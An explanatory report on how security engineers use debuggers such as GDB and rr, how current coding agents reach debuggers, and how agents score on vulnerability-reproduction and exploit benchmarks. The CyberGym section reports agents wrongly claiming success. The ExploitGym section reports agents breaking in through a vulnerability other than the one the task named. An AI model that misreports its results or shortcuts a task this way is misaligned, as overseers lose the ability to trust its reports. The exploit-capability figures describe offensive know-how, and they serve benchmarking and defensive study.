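# Interactive Debuggers and LLM Coding Agents in Security Work

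## What does an interactive debugger show a security engineer?

An interactive debugger lets its user pause a running program, inspect it and control it. GDB does this for programs in C and C++, and pdb does it for programs in Python. Security engineers use debuggers to find out why a program misbehaves on hostile input and whether an attacker could exploit the misbehaviour. The original fault often happens well before any visible symptom, and a debugger lets the engineer examine the program between the two.

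Coding agents now do some of this work. A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, calling tools and reading their output before choosing the next step. The software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory is called its scaffold. A typical scaffold lets the model search files, edit them and run commands in a terminal, so the model might search for a function's name in one turn, edit the code in the next, and then run the tests. The model's only information comes from its training, its instructions and the output of its tools.

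Static analysis means studying a program's code without running it, either as source or, if the source isn't available, as the machine instructions in the compiled file. Dynamic analysis means running the program and observing what it does. A debugger is one tool for dynamic analysis, but an engineer can also run a test suite, or add a line that prints a variable and run the program again. An agent without a debugger can therefore still do a good deal of dynamic analysis, so the difference between the experimental conditions "with a debugger" and "without a debugger" is smaller than it sounds.

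### How a debugger takes control

On Linux, a debugger controls a program through ptrace, a service of the operating system's kernel. The Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* entry calls the debugger the "tracer" and the program, or strictly one thread of it, the "tracee". The debugger can start the program itself or attach to one that is already running, if the kernel's permission check allows it. From then on, the program stops whenever it receives a signal, the kernel's notice of an event such as a crash, except for the kill signal. While the program is stopped, the debugger can read and overwrite its memory and the registers, the processor's small set of storage slots for the values in use at that instant. The debugger can then let the program continue, or let it execute a single instruction and stop again.

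Signals alone would mostly catch a program at the moment it fails. To stop it earlier, the engineer sets a breakpoint, a chosen place in the code where the debugger pauses the program. *Breakpoint Handling*, a page of GDB's internal documentation, explains that GDB usually overwrites the instruction at that place with one that causes an exception. When the processor reaches it, the exception gives GDB control. When the engineer resumes the program, GDB puts the original instruction back, executes just that one, reinserts the exception-causing instruction and lets the program continue.

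Some processors also support hardware breakpoints. A dedicated register holds the address, and the processor raises the exception when execution reaches it. This leaves the code unchanged, which matters when a program examines its own instructions. Ordinary software rarely does this, but some malware does so to detect an analyst. However, processors have only a few of these registers.

A breakpoint suits an engineer who knows where to look, but often the engineer knows only that some value is wrong. A watchpoint helps in that case by pausing the program whenever a chosen piece of memory changes. Red Hat's *Using GDB watchpoints to stop execution on data access and changes* recommends watchpoints for variables that become corrupted for no known reason. As with breakpoints, the processor can do the checking, within tight limits. According to GDB's *Watchpoints*, x86 processors have four debug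 registers, which watchpoints share with hardware breakpoints. Each register covers at most four bytes on the 32-bit chips that the page describes, and eight on 64-bit chips. That is enough for a counter or a pointer but far too little for a large buffer.

When a request does not fit, GDB falls back on a software watchpoint, which is very slow because GDB runs the program one instruction at a time and tests the watched value after each. A software watchpoint is also less exact: according to the GDB manual text in Villanova University's *Set Watchpoints*, it reports a change at the next statement, whereas a hardware watchpoint reports the instruction that made the change. So the engineer has to pick a few bytes to watch, which takes some idea of what went wrong.

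The GDB manual page that Ubuntu distributes covers the everyday commands for working with a stopped program. A backtrace prints the call stack, the chain of functions still in progress, from the one now executing back to the one that started the program. Another command prints the value of any variable or expression. Stepping runs the program one line or one instruction at a time, and the engineer can either follow a function call into its code or treat the whole call as one step.

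A debugger can also show the registers and the raw bytes of memory. An engineer needs these when there is no source code, or when a fault has corrupted memory so badly that the variable names no longer describe what the bytes contain. GDB also lets the user change a value and continue running the program, which is a quick way to test a guess about a bug. It can also open a core file, a snapshot of a program's memory at the moment of a crash. The user can inspect the call stack and variables in a core file but can't step through it, because the program is no longer running.

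### Memory bugs, sanitizers and proofs of concept

Programmers have to keep track of memory themselves in C and C++, and they sometimes make mistakes. A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it should not. In a buffer overflow, the program reads or writes past the end of the space set aside for some data. In a use-after-free, it uses memory it has already released. Another part of the program may be using that memory by then, so one part can read or overwrite the other's data even though every address involved still looks valid.

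A race condition is a bug whose outcome depends on the order in which threads, the parallel strands of one program, run. It can cause a use-after-free if one thread frees memory while another is still using it. The bug may appear only once in many thousands of runs.

These bugs may not crash the program immediately, so engineers use sanitizers to catch them early. A sanitizer is a set of checks compiled into a program that stop it and print a report when it misuses memory. AddressSanitizer, the best-known one for C and C++, puts forbidden margins around variables and blocks of memory and tests each access before it happens. Its report gives the kind of error and the call stack of the bad access. For a use-after-free, it also gives the call stacks from when the program allocated the memory and when it freed it. The checks slow the program down considerably, and the engineer must be able to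 recompile it, which rules out most malware and much commercial software.

A proof of concept, or PoC, is an input or small program that triggers a vulnerability, showing that it is real. People write some PoCs by hand, and others come from fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and keep the ones that crash it. Either way, a PoC gives the engineer a failure to start from but does not explain it.

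### One element too far

A toy program shows how the same bug looks in each of these tools. It stores ten readings and a count of them.

```c
 1  int readings[10];
 2  int count;
 3
 4  void clear_readings(void) {
 5      for (int i = 0; i <= 10; i++)
 6          readings[i] = 0;
 7  }
    ...
40  int average(int total) {
41      return total / count;
42  }
```

The main part of the program sets `count` to 10, calls `clear_readings`, takes ten measurements that add up to 250, and tries to calculate the average. The result should be 25, but the program crashes on line 41.

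Suppose the array starts at memory address 1000 and the compiler has put `count` directly after it. Each whole number takes four bytes, so element *i* is at 1000 + 4*i*. The last valid element, number 9, fills bytes 1036 to 1039, and `count` is at 1040. The loop should run while `i` is less than 10, but because of the `<=` it makes an eleventh pass, with `i` equal to 10, and writes a zero to 1040. Now `count` is 0. C does not check array bounds, so the program continues, takes its measurements, and much later divides 250 by zero. Conrod's *Tutorial*, a post on debugging backwards with GDB, starts from a program whose loop has the same error.

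The source contains the whole mistake, and a careful reader will spot it in a listing this short. But a reader who starts at the crash on line 41 will naturally search for what sets `count` and find a single harmless assignment of 10. The name `count` does not appear in `clear_readings`. The two are connected by their position in memory, which the compiler chose and the source does not record. Real cases, such as CVE-2022-1286 in mruby, a small interpreter for the Ruby language, involve far more code.

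With AddressSanitizer compiled in, the program stops on line 6 during the eleventh pass, before the zero lands anywhere. The report describes a four-byte write just past the end of `readings` and shows who called the function. For this bug that is nearly a complete diagnosis, and it took one command. It does rest on the margin that the sanitizer places between the two variables, though. Had the programmer declared the array and the counter as parts of one C structure, AddressSanitizer in its normal settings would have put no margin between them, and the run would have ended at the division as before. (A different sanitizer, one that checks array indices, would catch that version.)

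The debugger is less helpful at first. At the crash, the backtrace shows only `average` and its caller, because the function that caused the bug has already returned. Printing `count` gives 0, so the engineer knows which value is wrong but not why. The engineer then sets a watchpoint on `count` and restarts the program, which stops twice before the crash. At the first stop, `count` changes from 0 to 10, as it should. At the second, it changes from 10 to 0, and the program is inside `clear_readings`, just past the write on line 6. Printing `i` gives 10, and `readings[10]` and `count` have the same address, 1040, so the write to `readings[10]` on line 6 overwrote `count`. The same method would have worked on the version with a single structure.

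The watchpoint also helps when checking a proposed patch. One tempting patch makes `average` return 0 whenever `count` is 0. The PoC no longer crashes the program, but the program reports an average of 0 instead of 25, and the watchpoint still fires on line 6 because the overflow remains. Changing `<=` to `<` gives ten passes, one stop at the watchpoint and an average of 25. Both patches stop the crash, so an engineer who checked only for that would accept either one.

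### Recording a run and going backwards

The search was short because `count` changes only twice. If the program updated it ten thousand times, a forward search would stop at every legitimate update before the bad one. The engineer also had to restart the program, and a second run may differ from the first. Objects can be at different addresses, threads can run in a different order, and an intermittent bug may not appear.

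Record and replay removes both difficulties. The user records one run, then repeats it exactly and examines it forwards or backwards. ACM Queue's *Research for Practice* explains that most of what a process does follows entirely from its current state. The recorder therefore has to save only the rest, such as bytes arriving from a network, instead of every state the program passes through, which would be impractical. On replay, the same program with the same inputs goes through the same states.

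The best-documented tool of this kind is rr, which Mozilla began in order to catch intermittent test failures in Firefox. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works with unmodified programs on ordinary Linux. It records the results of system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel, and the timing of signals. Threads running on several processor cores at once would interfere with one another unpredictably, so rr runs one thread at a time and records when it switches between them.

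To repeat a switch at the right moment, rr must measure precisely how far the program has got. It uses a processor counter that tallies conditional branches, the points where code chooses between two paths, together with the contents of the registers. On replay, the program's memory and registers match the original almost perfectly, so an address that an engineer writes down during one replay is still right in another replay days later.

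The tool saves checkpoints as the replay moves forward. To go back, it restores an earlier checkpoint and runs forward to the desired point. This feels to the user like running backwards, although nothing executes in reverse. Combined with a watchpoint, it lets the user search backwards from a wrong value to the assignment that set it. The rr website gives an example from Firefox. A developer stops at a breakpoint and sees that the width of a page element is 12,000, which the developer knows is wrong. The developer sets a watchpoint on the width and tells the program to continue in reverse. It stops at the assignment that changed the width from 11,220 to 12,000.

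In the toy program, the engineer would start from the crash on line 41, set a watchpoint on `count` and run the program backwards. It would first stop in the eleventh pass of the loop. Even if `count` had been updated ten thousand times before that, the first stop would be the same, because running backwards reaches the most recent change first.

In *To Catch a Failure* (O'Callahan, Huey and colleagues, 2020), a discussion of rr, Robert O'Callahan says that for C and C++ this "almost amounts to a programming superpower". His enthusiasm is unsurprising, since he led the work on rr and later co-founded a company that makes debugging tools. But developers at Mozilla and elsewhere also took up rr for everyday debugging, which its makers had not planned. This is evidence that rr is popular among people who already know how to debug, though it doesn't measure how much faster they fix bugs.

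The drawbacks of rr are better documented. On programs that do little in parallel, O'Callahan and colleagues measured slowdowns of less than a factor of two, and the project's website reports that a ten-minute Firefox test run can take as little as twelve minutes to record. Heavily parallel programs slow down much more because rr runs only one thread at a time. This also hides bugs that arise only when several cores see memory change in different orders. rr also depends on that branch counter, which most cloud providers in 2017 did not make available to the virtual machines they rented out, so rr did not work there.

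For races, rr has an optional "chaos mode" that randomises the order in which threads run. The developers added it after some Firefox failures did not appear under rr in as many as 100,000 attempts. Once a failure appears in a recording, the engineer can replay it at will. This matters more for races than for most bugs, because pausing a live program with an ordinary debugger disturbs the timing that causes races.

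GDB has had its own recorder since version 7.0, released in September 2009. The recorder logs executed instructions and can go back only as far as that log, according to the GDB manual, so the user has to switch it on before the fault occurs.

### Where debuggers fit in security work

Crash triage means sorting crashes by cause and danger. A fuzzer can produce hundreds of crashing inputs overnight, many of which trigger the same bug. Engineers can sort most of them using call stacks and sanitizer reports, and they open a debugger for the unclear cases, for instance to see whether bytes from the input became part of the address the program was about to write to. Root-cause analysis means tracing a symptom back to the faulty line, as in the `count` example above. Checking a patch means confirming that it removed the faulty write as well as the resulting crash. Engineers also use debuggers for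 malware analysis and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source or documentation), and researchers have studied how practitioners do both.

Malware analysts run samples early and frequently, mostly without a debugger. For *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 professionals from 18 companies and identified five common workflows, all of which included executing the sample. The analysts usually did this in a virtual machine, with monitoring tools that logged the sample's file, process and network activity.

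Analysts mentioned debuggers for a narrower task, unpacking malware. Malware authors often "pack" their code by encrypting or scrambling it so that it is readable only while it runs. Seven analysts let the sample unpack itself, and three did it by stepping through the sample in a debugger. When a sample did nothing visible, some analysts read its code to learn what it was waiting for.

Reverse engineers tend to work in the opposite order, reading a program before running it. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, asked 16 experienced practitioners to share their screens and recreate a recent piece of work. Eleven of them looked for vulnerabilities, four analysed malware and one did both. Their work had three phases. They began with an overview, in which 15 listed the text strings and system functions that appeared in the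 program and seven ran it briefly to see how it behaved. Next they scanned the parts that looked promising for familiar patterns, seldom reading line by line. They then ran experiments to answer the specific questions this raised. Thirteen ran the program under chosen conditions to test a hypothesis, and 12 used a debugger to do it. They used what they learned to go back to scanning with better questions.

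One participant had worked out from the code that the program needed two input files, each with a certain string in its first line, to reach a part that looked vulnerable. She ran it in a debugger with such files and examined memory at that point. Because she already knew from the code where to stop and what to look for, she could use the debugger to confirm or refute one specific claim. Another participant suspected that a program could read uninitialized memory. He read through each path in the function, found that every one either initialized the value or made the program exit, and dropped the idea without running anything.

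Votipka and colleagues warn against treating their counts as rates for the profession. The participants were also retracing work they had already finished, so the sessions were probably more orderly than the original search. Even so, the pattern suggests that experts don't usually start with the debugger.

Nine participants sometimes answered a question by reading code line by line instead of using a debugger, either because the passage was short (the researchers saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way) or because running the program was too much trouble. One was studying software from a cheap camera and would have had to emulate the device to run it.

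Switching between the two kinds of tool was also tedious. Fourteen of the 16 participants had to transfer addresses and values manually from the program that displayed the code to the one that ran it, and four kept both open side by side to make this easier. Another participant stayed with static tools because switching looked "a little daunting" when the first environment was already set up.

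## Do current coding agents have a debugger?

Most coding agents in late 2026 have no built-in debugger, but nearly all of them can run shell commands, which can start one. A claim that an agent lacks a debugger may therefore mean only that it has no built-in one.

An agent may be unable to use a debugger because it has no shell, its sandbox contains no debugger, or the kernel blocks it from controlling another program. A user's settings can also prevent debugger use. Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* explains how users can restrict Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to chosen commands. A list that allowed only `git` and `npm` would rule out GDB.

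In other cases, GDB is installed and the agent could start it from the shell, but the model's tool list doesn't mention it. Sometimes the scaffold does offer a debugger, but the model seldom calls it. Garg and Huang (2026) found this in *Debug2Fix* when they gave debugging tools directly to their main agent.

Installing GDB helps in the first case and does nothing in the last. A benchmark score alone cannot tell them apart.

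### What the agents ship with

As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists no debugger among the built-in tools of its coding agent, Claude Code. The tools read, search and edit files, run shell commands, fetch web pages and start other agents. The closest to a debugger is LSP, which connects the agent to a language server, the program that lets an editor jump to a function's definition or flag a type error. LSP provides static analysis and stays inactive until the user installs a plugin for the relevant language.

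Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI also normally reach a debugger through the shell. In August 2026, Google described its shell tool as the agent's main way to act on its environment beyond simple file edits. Codex CLI has more capable shell access. *Codex CLI Built-In Tool Surface* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a shell tool in version 0.136, from June, and a second tool that runs commands in a terminal and is on by default on macOS and Linux.

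GitHub Copilot is several products, which differ in whether they have a debugger. For Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* described terminal, browser and desktop-control tools in November 2026, but no debugger. The command-line version can run shell tasks and use language servers. Its only built-in connection to an outside tool server was to GitHub itself, according to GitHub's *Command-line commands* in July 2026.

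Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger development environment, does have a debugger for Copilot. Microsoft's *Stop Hunting Bugs* (2026) announced an upgraded "Debugger Agent" in April. The agent proposes a cause for the bug, sets breakpoints and waits while the developer reproduces the failure. At each stop it reads the variables and the call stack to test that cause. If the developer approves a fix, the agent applies it and runs the session again. The developer has to switch Copilot to Debugger mode first, so an agent in its ordinary mode may never use the debugger. JetBrains, which makes competing development environments, advertised in August 2026 that its agent, Junie, "debugs with the real debugger".

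Researchers often build on SWE-agent and OpenHands, which are both open source. According to a guide on DEV Community, SWE-agent sends a shell command to a sandbox and receives the printed output and an exit code. It also loads "tool bundles", folders of scripts with a description for the model, so a researcher could add a debugger as a bundle. In April 2026, Garg and Huang grouped both agents with others that mostly read code or add print statements and rerun the program.

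### Why one command at a time is awkward

A simple shell tool starts a command, waits for it to finish and returns what it printed. This works well for a test suite, but GDB normally prints a prompt and waits for instructions before doing anything useful. It quits at once if nothing is connected to its input, and if something is connected but sends no instructions, it waits until the tool's time limit.

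As of September 2026, Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process, with a limit of two minutes unless the model sets a longer limit. A command that reaches the limit usually moves to the background. The model can then read its output or stop it, but Anthropic lists no tool for sending it input.

A shell that stays open between commands doesn't by itself let an agent use a debugger interactively, because a debugging session takes place inside a single command. Anthropic's *Bash tool* page, written for developers who build their own agents, described such a shell in June 2026. The same shell process serves every call, so a change of folder or a variable set in one command carries over to the next. The September 2025 version of the page stated that the tool could not handle interactive commands and returned results only when a command finished.

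When the debugger exits, it normally kills the program it started, so the agent loses the paused state and cannot inspect it further.

### Scripts and persistent terminals

One way round this is to give the debugger all its instructions at the start. GDB has a batch mode that carries out a list of commands and exits. For the toy program from the previous section, compiled with debugging information as `readings`, a single shell command repeats the engineer's search:

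```sh
gdb -batch -ex 'watch count' -ex 'run' -ex 'continue' \
    -ex 'print i' -ex 'backtrace' ./readings
```

The `continue` command runs the program past the harmless first stop to the faulty write, where GDB prints `i` and the call stack and then exits. Any agent with a shell and GDB can do this without a special tool.

However, whoever writes the script must choose the commands before seeing any output. The engineer printed `i` after seeing where the program had stopped, but the script's writer had to guess that the second stop would be the interesting one. If the guess is wrong, the agent has to run the program again. That is easy with a small program that behaves the same way every time, but harder with a race condition, unless the agent has first recorded the run with a tool such as rr.

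Another option is a script that prints a few values at each stop and continues automatically. If `count` changed ten thousand times, the log would be very long, but agents are fairly good at searching text files. Claude Code returns a successful command's output directly if it is under roughly 30,000 characters. It saves longer output to a file for the model to search and shows only a short preview.

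An agent can instead keep the debugger open and send it commands one at a time. This requires a pseudo-terminal, which the operating system provides as a software substitute for a keyboard and screen. Codex CLI's terminal tool works this way. *Unified execution*, the change that introduced it, gave each running program a session number, so one call could start GDB and later calls could send commands to the same session. The original version was experimental, waited at most 60 seconds per call and returned at most 128 KiB of output. By May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* listed it among the features users could turn on or off. Superagentic AI's *Tools Catalog*, from a much smaller project, lists debuggers among the intended uses of a similar tool.

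In April 2026, Visual Studio Code gave agents a tool for sending input to a background terminal. According to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.115* (2026), agents could previously read such a terminal but not type into it, so they could not respond to a command that timed out while waiting for input. In May, GitHub (2026) announced that agents could read and write to any open terminal, presumably including one where a developer had already paused a program in GDB. It is less clear whether this still holds in a default session, because by November Microsoft was describing a different built-in shell tool as the default and tying the editor's terminal controls mainly to an older setup that it plans to remove in February 2027.

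Gemini CLI can also run interactive programs if a setting allows it, but its documentation describes the user typing into them, after pressing Tab to switch keyboard input to the running program. In July 2026, Google's *Execute shell commands* suggested that users run highly interactive programs in a separate window. That is reasonable for a text editor, but it does little to help an agent debug on its own.

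An agent whose scaffold has no such feature can still use GDB, even if its tool runs only one command at a time. Utilities such as tmux keep a terminal open in the background and accept keystrokes from separate shell commands. However, the model has to come up with this workaround and manage the session itself.

The agent also has to detect when the debugger has finished replying. SWE-agent's sandbox, for example, recognises the end of a command by a marker in the shell. The shell won't reach that marker while GDB is waiting at its own prompt, so interactive programs need separate handling. A crude alternative is to wait for a fixed time, but the agent reads only part of the output if the wait is too short, and every step becomes slow if it is too long.

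### Connectors

A connector handles much of this for the model. Most connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent to find and call outside tools. Many also rely on the older Debug Adapter Protocol (DAP), which lets one editor control debuggers for many languages. For instance, the agent requests a breakpoint over MCP, and the editor passes the request to the debugger over DAP. The debugger keeps running between calls, so the program can stay paused.

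LLDB, the LLVM compiler project's debugger, is similar to GDB and has built-in MCP support. In June 2025, LLVM's *Document MCP support in LLDB* (2025) warned that the feature would probably change a good deal. A year later, LLVM's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* described a small helper program, shipped with LLDB, that connects it to agents such as Claude Code. The program gives the model a single tool, which passes LLDB any command a person could type. The model can therefore set watchpoints and access raw memory, but it has to know the commands and interpret output meant for people.

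JetBrains took the opposite approach in CLion, its environment for C and C++. Its *CLion 2026.2 Is Here* (2026) announced a debugger "skill" for use with GDB, LLDB and DAP debuggers. A skill is a set of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. By November 2026, JetBrains' *Agentic debugging* listed separate tools for starting a session, setting breakpoints, stepping, changing values, and reading variables, call stacks, registers, memory and machine instructions. It listed no tool for setting watchpoints, although a watchpoint found the bug in the toy example.

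The CLion plugin is on by default, but the user has to turn on the MCP server and connect the agent to it. To use the skill in Claude Code or Codex outside CLion, the user must install it there as well.

Microsoft's *DebugMCP* is a Visual Studio Code extension that lets agents use the editor's debugger. Its listing on Glama, a catalogue of MCP connectors, names two Microsoft employees as maintainers and includes C++, Rust and Python among the supported languages. One reader of Microsoft's April announcement complained in the comments that the extension was broken and had gone months without an update. That is a single complaint, but an extension with two maintainers may not be supported as well as a feature built into the editor.

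*Debugger MCP*, from the software company Speakeasy, works with any DAP debugger. It handles the timing problem by making the agent's continue call return only once the program has stopped again. The reply includes the location and the local variables.

Individual developers have also published connectors, including some for GDB and for WinDbg, Microsoft's debugger for Windows. Archestra's *LLDB MCP server* is a catalogue entry for one such project, which links to a demonstration on a buffer overflow.

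A demonstration that a connector can work doesn't show that agents solve more problems with it. LLVM's documentation, JetBrains' documentation and Microsoft's announcement of the Visual Studio agent give no figures on that. JetBrains reports that Junie came first in one run of SWE-Rebench, a benchmark of software repairs, resolving 61.6% of the tasks. But that result compares whole agents with different models and instructions, so it can't show how much the debugger contributed.

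Extra tools can also make an agent perform worse. GitHub found that Copilot resolved 2 to 5 percentage points fewer benchmark tasks with its full set of built-in tools than with a trimmed set, because the agent ignored instructions and called tools it didn't need. GitHub cut the core set to 13 tools, which cover reading and editing files, searching and using the terminal. This result gives vendors a decent reason to leave a debugger out of the default set, although GitHub wasn't testing debuggers. CLion can keep its debugger descriptions out of the model's context until the agent asks for them, which suggests that JetBrains has a related concern.

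### How much is really absent

Claude Code's default tool list doesn't include a debugger, but the agent can run the batch command above if it has a shell and a copy of GDB. Codex CLI on Linux can also keep a debugging session open, and Copilot has a debugger in Visual Studio's Debugger mode. "Absence" is most accurate for agents in a locked-down sandbox, which many benchmarks use.

By April 2026, LLDB had had a connector for most of a year, and Microsoft was upgrading its existing debugging agent. Garg and Huang still wrote that month that debuggers had "surprisingly not made their way into coding agents". Their remark is more accurate as a comment on habits, since an agent can keep adding print statements even when GDB is available. In an experiment, "without a debugger" may therefore mean only that the researchers added no debugging tool. If the sandbox contained GDB and the agent had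 a shell, it could have used GDB anyway, and readers would need the log of its commands to know whether it did.

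## How well do agents do on security tasks without dedicated debugging tools?

Coding agents without dedicated debugging tools did badly on security benchmarks in 2025. One benchmark paper attributed the low scores partly to the lack of a debugger. Agents have since become good at reproducing known bugs, but most of their attempts to turn a bug into a working exploit still fail.

### Where the claim comes from

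*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities from 29 open-source C and C++ projects. The researchers started with 898 candidates and had a team of LLM agents rebuild each vulnerable program, trigger the bug and confirm that a patch removed it. Two of the researchers then checked the surviving cases by hand.

The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, the agent receives the source code and a description of a known vulnerability, and has to write a PoC. In the second, it also receives a working PoC and the call stack from the crash, and has to patch the program. A PoC counts if a sanitizer reports the right kind of error in the expected place. A patch counts if the program still compiles and the original PoC no longer triggers the sanitizer. The patch test is lenient because it doesn't check whether the program still works as intended. In the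 toy program from the first section, deleting the loop in `clear_readings` would pass.

The three agents tested were SWE-agent, OpenHands and the open-source programming assistant Aider. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best results across all 200 bugs, succeeding on 18.0% of PoCs and 34.0% of patches. The models are several generations old, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

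The success rates were also noisy. On a subset of 80 bugs, OpenHands and the same model wrote working PoCs for only 8.8%, about half the rate on the full set. Lee and colleagues repeated one pairing of agent and model five times, and its success rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points, or about six tasks in 80. In a single run of that size, it would be hard to tell whether a tool had helped with three or four more bugs.

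The failed patches fell into four categories. Sometimes the agent produced no patch, usually because it had used up its budget reading code. Sometimes the patch was in the wrong format, which accounted for 62% of OpenHands' failures. (One of its patches changed about 7,000 lines, where the other two agents changed fewer than ten.) Other patches didn't compile, and the rest compiled but left the vulnerability in place, typically because the agent had misunderstood the cause. For example, SWE-agent attributed one mruby bug to a single file, but the correct patch changed three. A debugger could plausibly help with that kind of mistake, but not with formatting errors.

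Lee and colleagues gave three main reasons for the failed PoCs. Many projects contain many files, so the agents struggled to trace how data reaches the faulty code. The agents also made poor use of the scripts supplied for building and running the programs, and long build logs buried the useful output. Finally, the agents did not use a debugger. Lee and colleagues wrote that this "significantly impedes" crafting precise inputs, which requires stepping through the program and inspecting its memory at the point of the bug.

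This third reason is the researchers' interpretation of failed runs. They did not compare agents with and without a debugger, or count how many failures each reason explained. The phrase "failure to utilize a debugger" also leaves unclear whether the agents ignored an installed copy of GDB or had no debugger to use. DebugHarness, a later system, used a debugger on SEC-bench, but to repair bugs.

Lee and colleagues also offer a competing explanation. Most of the PoCs require exact control over individual bytes, and they argue that current models can't reason well enough about a running program's memory layout. If they are right, a model might be unable to use the relevant bytes even when a debugger shows them.

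### Reproducing known bugs

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested PoC writing on a much larger scale, with 1,507 bugs from 188 projects. The bugs all came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually fuzzes open-source software. The agent receives the unpatched source code and a description of the bug, typically about 24 words long. The median project has 1,117 files and nearly 390,000 lines of code. The agent writes an input file and submits it to a separate environment, which runs the program and returns its output and exit code. The agent can then revise and resubmit the file. A PoC succeeds if it triggers a sanitizer in the unpatched program but not in the patched one.

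This arrangement makes a debugger awkward to use because the prebuilt program runs in the separate environment, so an agent would have to compile its own copy before stepping through it. Some agents did compile the software, and one installed a missing tool for viewing binary files, so agents could probably have used GDB. Wang and colleagues published the ten commands that each agent used most, and most of these searched for files or displayed them. Agents may still have used a debugger occasionally, since the lists leave out less common commands.

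A debugger might help while the agent is still looking for an input that triggers the bug. Once it finds one, it gets a sanitizer report and its work is nearly done. Until then, it may get very little information. The program might reject one input after a few bytes and come within a single byte of the bug on another, yet exit normally both times. A breakpoint in the vulnerable function would distinguish the two, as would a print statement if the agent had compiled its own copy of the program.

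At publication, the best result on the full benchmark was 17.9%, from OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4. On a random subset of 300 bugs, GPT-5 reached 22.0% when set to reason at length and 7.7% when set to reason as little as possible, with the same tools in both cases.

Changing the scaffold had less effect on the overall score. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in OpenHands, Codex CLI and two agents built for hacking competitions, one of them EnIGMA. All four solved a similar share of the bugs, but they solved different ones. Together they solved 18.4%, nearly twice the best individual score, though some of that gain probably came from having four attempts.

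Many of the failures had little to do with debugging. In about 30% of runs with OpenHands and GPT-4.1, the agent gave up early or wrongly claimed success. In nearly 20%, it wrote out very long inputs character by character, which often exceeded its output limit. It also made about 30 file searches per run, roughly eight of which failed. Wang and colleagues concluded that agents need "more advanced tools" for complicated PoCs, as well as better reasoning and understanding of code.

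Scores then rose quickly. With one attempt per bug, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 83%, according to a reference page also titled *CyberGym*. In August 2026, the security company TrendAI reported 97.0% for its system, which put it first on the leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 84.5%.

TrendAI says its closest rivals all use the same frontier models, and that the differences between them come from the engineering around those models. TrendAI has an interest in saying so, but a scaffold can plausibly add several points at this level. That engineering could include better tools, better instructions or more attempts at each bug, so the ranking doesn't show how much a debugger would contribute.

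Reproducing a bug from a description is only part of a security engineer's job. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to finding the bug, writing the PoC and producing the patch, using 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder in a different way. Its 344 bugs come from three very large programs: 103 from V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, 104 from SpiderMonkey, its counterpart in Firefox, and 137 from the Linux kernel. The agent is told which source files to examine, what type of vulnerability to look for and what kind of crash to produce, but it gets no description of the bug. Each agent had 90 minutes and its default tools, and its instructions prohibited fuzzing.

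The best combination, Codex CLI with GPT-5.5, solved 201 of the 344 bugs, or 58.4%. It solved 49 in V8, 46 in SpiderMonkey and 106 in Linux. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 solved 106 overall and ran out of time on 208. It did much better on the tasks it finished in time, solving 91.2% of those in Linux, but the tasks it finished were probably easier.

GPT-5.5 solved 77.4% of the Linux bugs, although it presumably couldn't attach a debugger to the kernel, which ran in a virtual machine controlled by a server outside the agent's sandbox. That score is surprising if a debugger is essential. The model solved fewer than half of the bugs in either browser engine. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how a program reaches the bug. The kernel has well-defined system calls, but a JavaScript program can only influence a browser engine indirectly, by getting the engine to compile and optimise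 its code in a particular way.

Lee and colleagues' automatic judge rejected 3,486 PoCs across all the agents, and only 132 of those had caused a genuine crash in the vulnerable program. The rest produced no sanitizer report and no crash to trace to its cause. A debugger might still have shown how far the input got, but some of these attempts were unfinished scripts that stopped with an ordinary JavaScript error, and the error message would usually be enough to explain the failure.

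OpenAI has since reported higher scores. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the company's September 2026 figures as 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From a crash to an exploit

Writing an exploit usually takes a much more detailed knowledge of what is in memory and where than writing a PoC does, because an exploit has to make the program do something the attacker wants, rather than just fail. A debugger provides this kind of information, so exploitation is a better place than PoC generation to look for the effects of not having one.

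In *ExploitGym* (May 2026), Wang, Schiller and colleagues gave agents 898 tasks of this kind. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it. It succeeds if it gains the ability to run unauthorized code and proves this by retrieving a secret from the target. Another agent then checks that it used the intended vulnerability, because some agents got in through a different one.

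The researchers compiled the ordinary programs without sanitizers, because those would have stopped any exploit. They also turned off standard defences for the main experiment and set a limit of two hours per task. The numbers of successes were:

| Model and agent | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Code | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
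| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The best agent succeeded on 17.5% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder than ordinary programs, and the weaker models' results fit that description. But Mythos Preview succeeded on almost the same share of tasks in both, 20.5% and 20.6%, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better on V8. The kernel was harder for both models, especially Mythos Preview, which succeeded on only 6.2% of kernel tasks.

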